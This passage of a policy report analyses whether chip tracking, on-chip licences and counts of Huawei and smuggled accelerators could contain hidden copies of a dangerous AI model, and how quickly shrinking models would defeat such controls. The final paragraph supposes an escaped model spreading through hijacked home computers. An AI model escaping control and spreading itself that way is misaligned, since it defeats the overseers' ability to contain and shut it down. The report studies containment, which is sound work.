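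As of 18 November, negotiators were still deciding whether and how to include the bill in the annual defence act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, identifies two weaknesses in the March text. The Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of pings, which might give owners time to move chips before each visit, and it would have up to a year to impose any requirement. The main provision also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would leave out the large stock of chips in the United States.

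For a shutdown, tracking would mainly help inspectors count chips. If a chip stopped replying, they would know that something was missing, but not where it had gone. Tracking also wouldn't show whether a chip that replied from the right city was running a banned model. An American law can't make Huawei track its chips, so Beijing would have to pass its own law.

### Chips that need permission to run

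A licence built into the chip is the only one of these controls that could stop a hidden copy even if no one had found it. The chip would check for a digitally signed licence that expires, for instance, every month, and would slow down or stop without a new one. In a shutdown, the authorities would not renew the licences of unregistered chips.

No such system is in general use, and Congress is moving away from it. *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill of that name, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause means only that the bill doesn't require such devices, though the group concludes that the bill forbids them. Nvidia opposes them outright, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

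Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its concern is also about security. Anyone who stole the signing key, or found a flaw in the lock, might be able to disable the chips in every hospital and bank that used them. Foreign governments would also hesitate to buy hardware that Washington could disable. A joint system could require signatures from both countries, but then either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

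Licences would also come too late for most existing hardware, since MIRI estimates that secure ones are still two to five years away. If every new chip required a licence from the start of 2029, and the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, chips that didn't require one would make up only a sixteenth of the total three years later. But about 320 million H100-equivalents of them, sixteen times the stock at the end of 2025, would remain until they wore out.

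### Huawei and smuggled chips

Controls imposed by the United States alone would miss most of the chips that Huawei makes and that smugglers bring into China. Huawei's output is small when measured by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million.

Huawei's chips matter more when hardware is measured by memory. About 1.2 million of its 2026 chips have 128 gigabytes of memory each, enough in total to hold more than 70,000 copies of Kimi K3 if their owners used them for nothing else. Tighter export controls could seriously limit China's ability to train new frontier models but still leave it plenty of hardware to run old ones.

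Smuggling adds to this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for about 27,000 copies at 24 chips each. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. But it draws on court cases and on reporting from the grey market, where one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, enough for around ten copies.

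Selling these chips isn't illegal in China. If Beijing joined a shutdown, it could change the law and send the police to sellers who now advertise online. It could also count Huawei's output fairly easily, because a few Chinese factories make the company's processors and memory. American officials could count other designers' chips in a similar way. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.

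China would depend just as much on the United States, because the United States has most of the world's accelerators and so most of the hardware that could run a hidden copy. If both countries took part, counting chips could cover nearly all new production and most large existing clusters. It would still miss small sets of older chips that have already changed hands.

### The growing stock

The number of chips that governments would have to control is rising quickly. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. At the recent rate of growth, total sales would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, which fits Epoch AI's forecast of 23 million from Nvidia alone this year.

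Even these figures understate the growth in what people can do with the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also counts memory and the links between chips, which the treaty's threshold for a cluster mostly leaves out.

Old chips also stay useful. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using a leading chip design to train frontier models a median of 3.9 years after its release, but companies keep such chips for other work. As large companies replace their H100s, they may sell many of them second-hand to buyers who are harder to trace.

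### Smaller models with the same abilities

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for training falls, and in these it halves every six to eight months. The cost of running a model at a given level has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Those costs also reflect cheaper chips and price competition, so they don't directly indicate how much memory a future model will need.

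Comparing the sizes of actual models is more informative. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. A year later, Google released Gemma 2, with 27 billion. Gemma scored slightly higher in a ranking of users' preferences (1,286 against 1,275) and on difficult science questions (36% against 31%). If the GPT-4 figure is right, the number of weights needed for that level of performance fell 67-fold in a year, halving every two months.

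Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-weight Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. But Qwen did slightly worse than o1 on the science questions, and Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Its data end in August 2025, and the best downloadable models have since become much larger. Models that fit on a gaming card may therefore be considerably more than a year behind on long, difficult tasks such as hacking a whole network.

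### How long hardware control could hold

Suppose an ability now requires Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, and the memory needed for it halves every h months. It will fit into a memory of size m, in terabytes, after

t = h × log₂(1.56/m) months

A rate of two months matches the fall from GPT-4 to Gemma. Eight months, the slowest of the three estimates for training, serves here as a cautious guess because nobody has measured the rate for hacking or biology.

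| The ability fits on | Halving every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 192-gigabyte accelerator | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| One 128-gigabyte desktop computer | 7 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| One 32-gigabyte gaming card | 11 months | 22 months | 45 months |

If Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3, a model with its abilities would be able to run on a gaming card between October 2027 and August 2030, with September 2028 as the middle case. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag would give an earlier date. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches June's Claude Mythos 5 in hacking, so by that estimate a model on a gaming card would match them in hacking by June 2027. One to four years from Kimi's release seems more reasonable, given the doubts about how well small models do on long tasks.

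The calculation assumes that developers keep making smaller models at about the recent rate, and that all of a large model's dangerous capabilities can fit into a file about a fiftieth of its size. Neither assumption is certain. Small models can store fewer facts, which might matter more for biology than for hacking.

A halt to training would slow the process, because somebody has to train the smaller models. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so a 27-billion-weight model trained on 6 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit. That would take about two years on 16 H100s, the largest set that could stay unregistered. But developers could instead fine-tune an existing small model on Kimi's answers. A run at the draft's fine-tuning limit of 10²³ FLOP would take about ten weeks on the same 16 chips.

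How long hardware limits would work therefore depends on who might misuse the model. A government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group can already run one copy of Kimi K3 on hardware that the proposed register would not cover. The limits might stop people who can afford only a home computer for one to four years, if cloud companies also checked their customers. Controls on large-scale use could work for longer, as long as both countries kept counting chips and dangerous models still needed accelerators.

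Once a model with a dangerous ability can run on a gaming card, counting accelerators would no longer limit large-scale use either. Gamers own many millions of suitable cards, and an escaped model that small could spread through hijacked home computers without needing a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers, and the drafts don't propose to register individual home computers.
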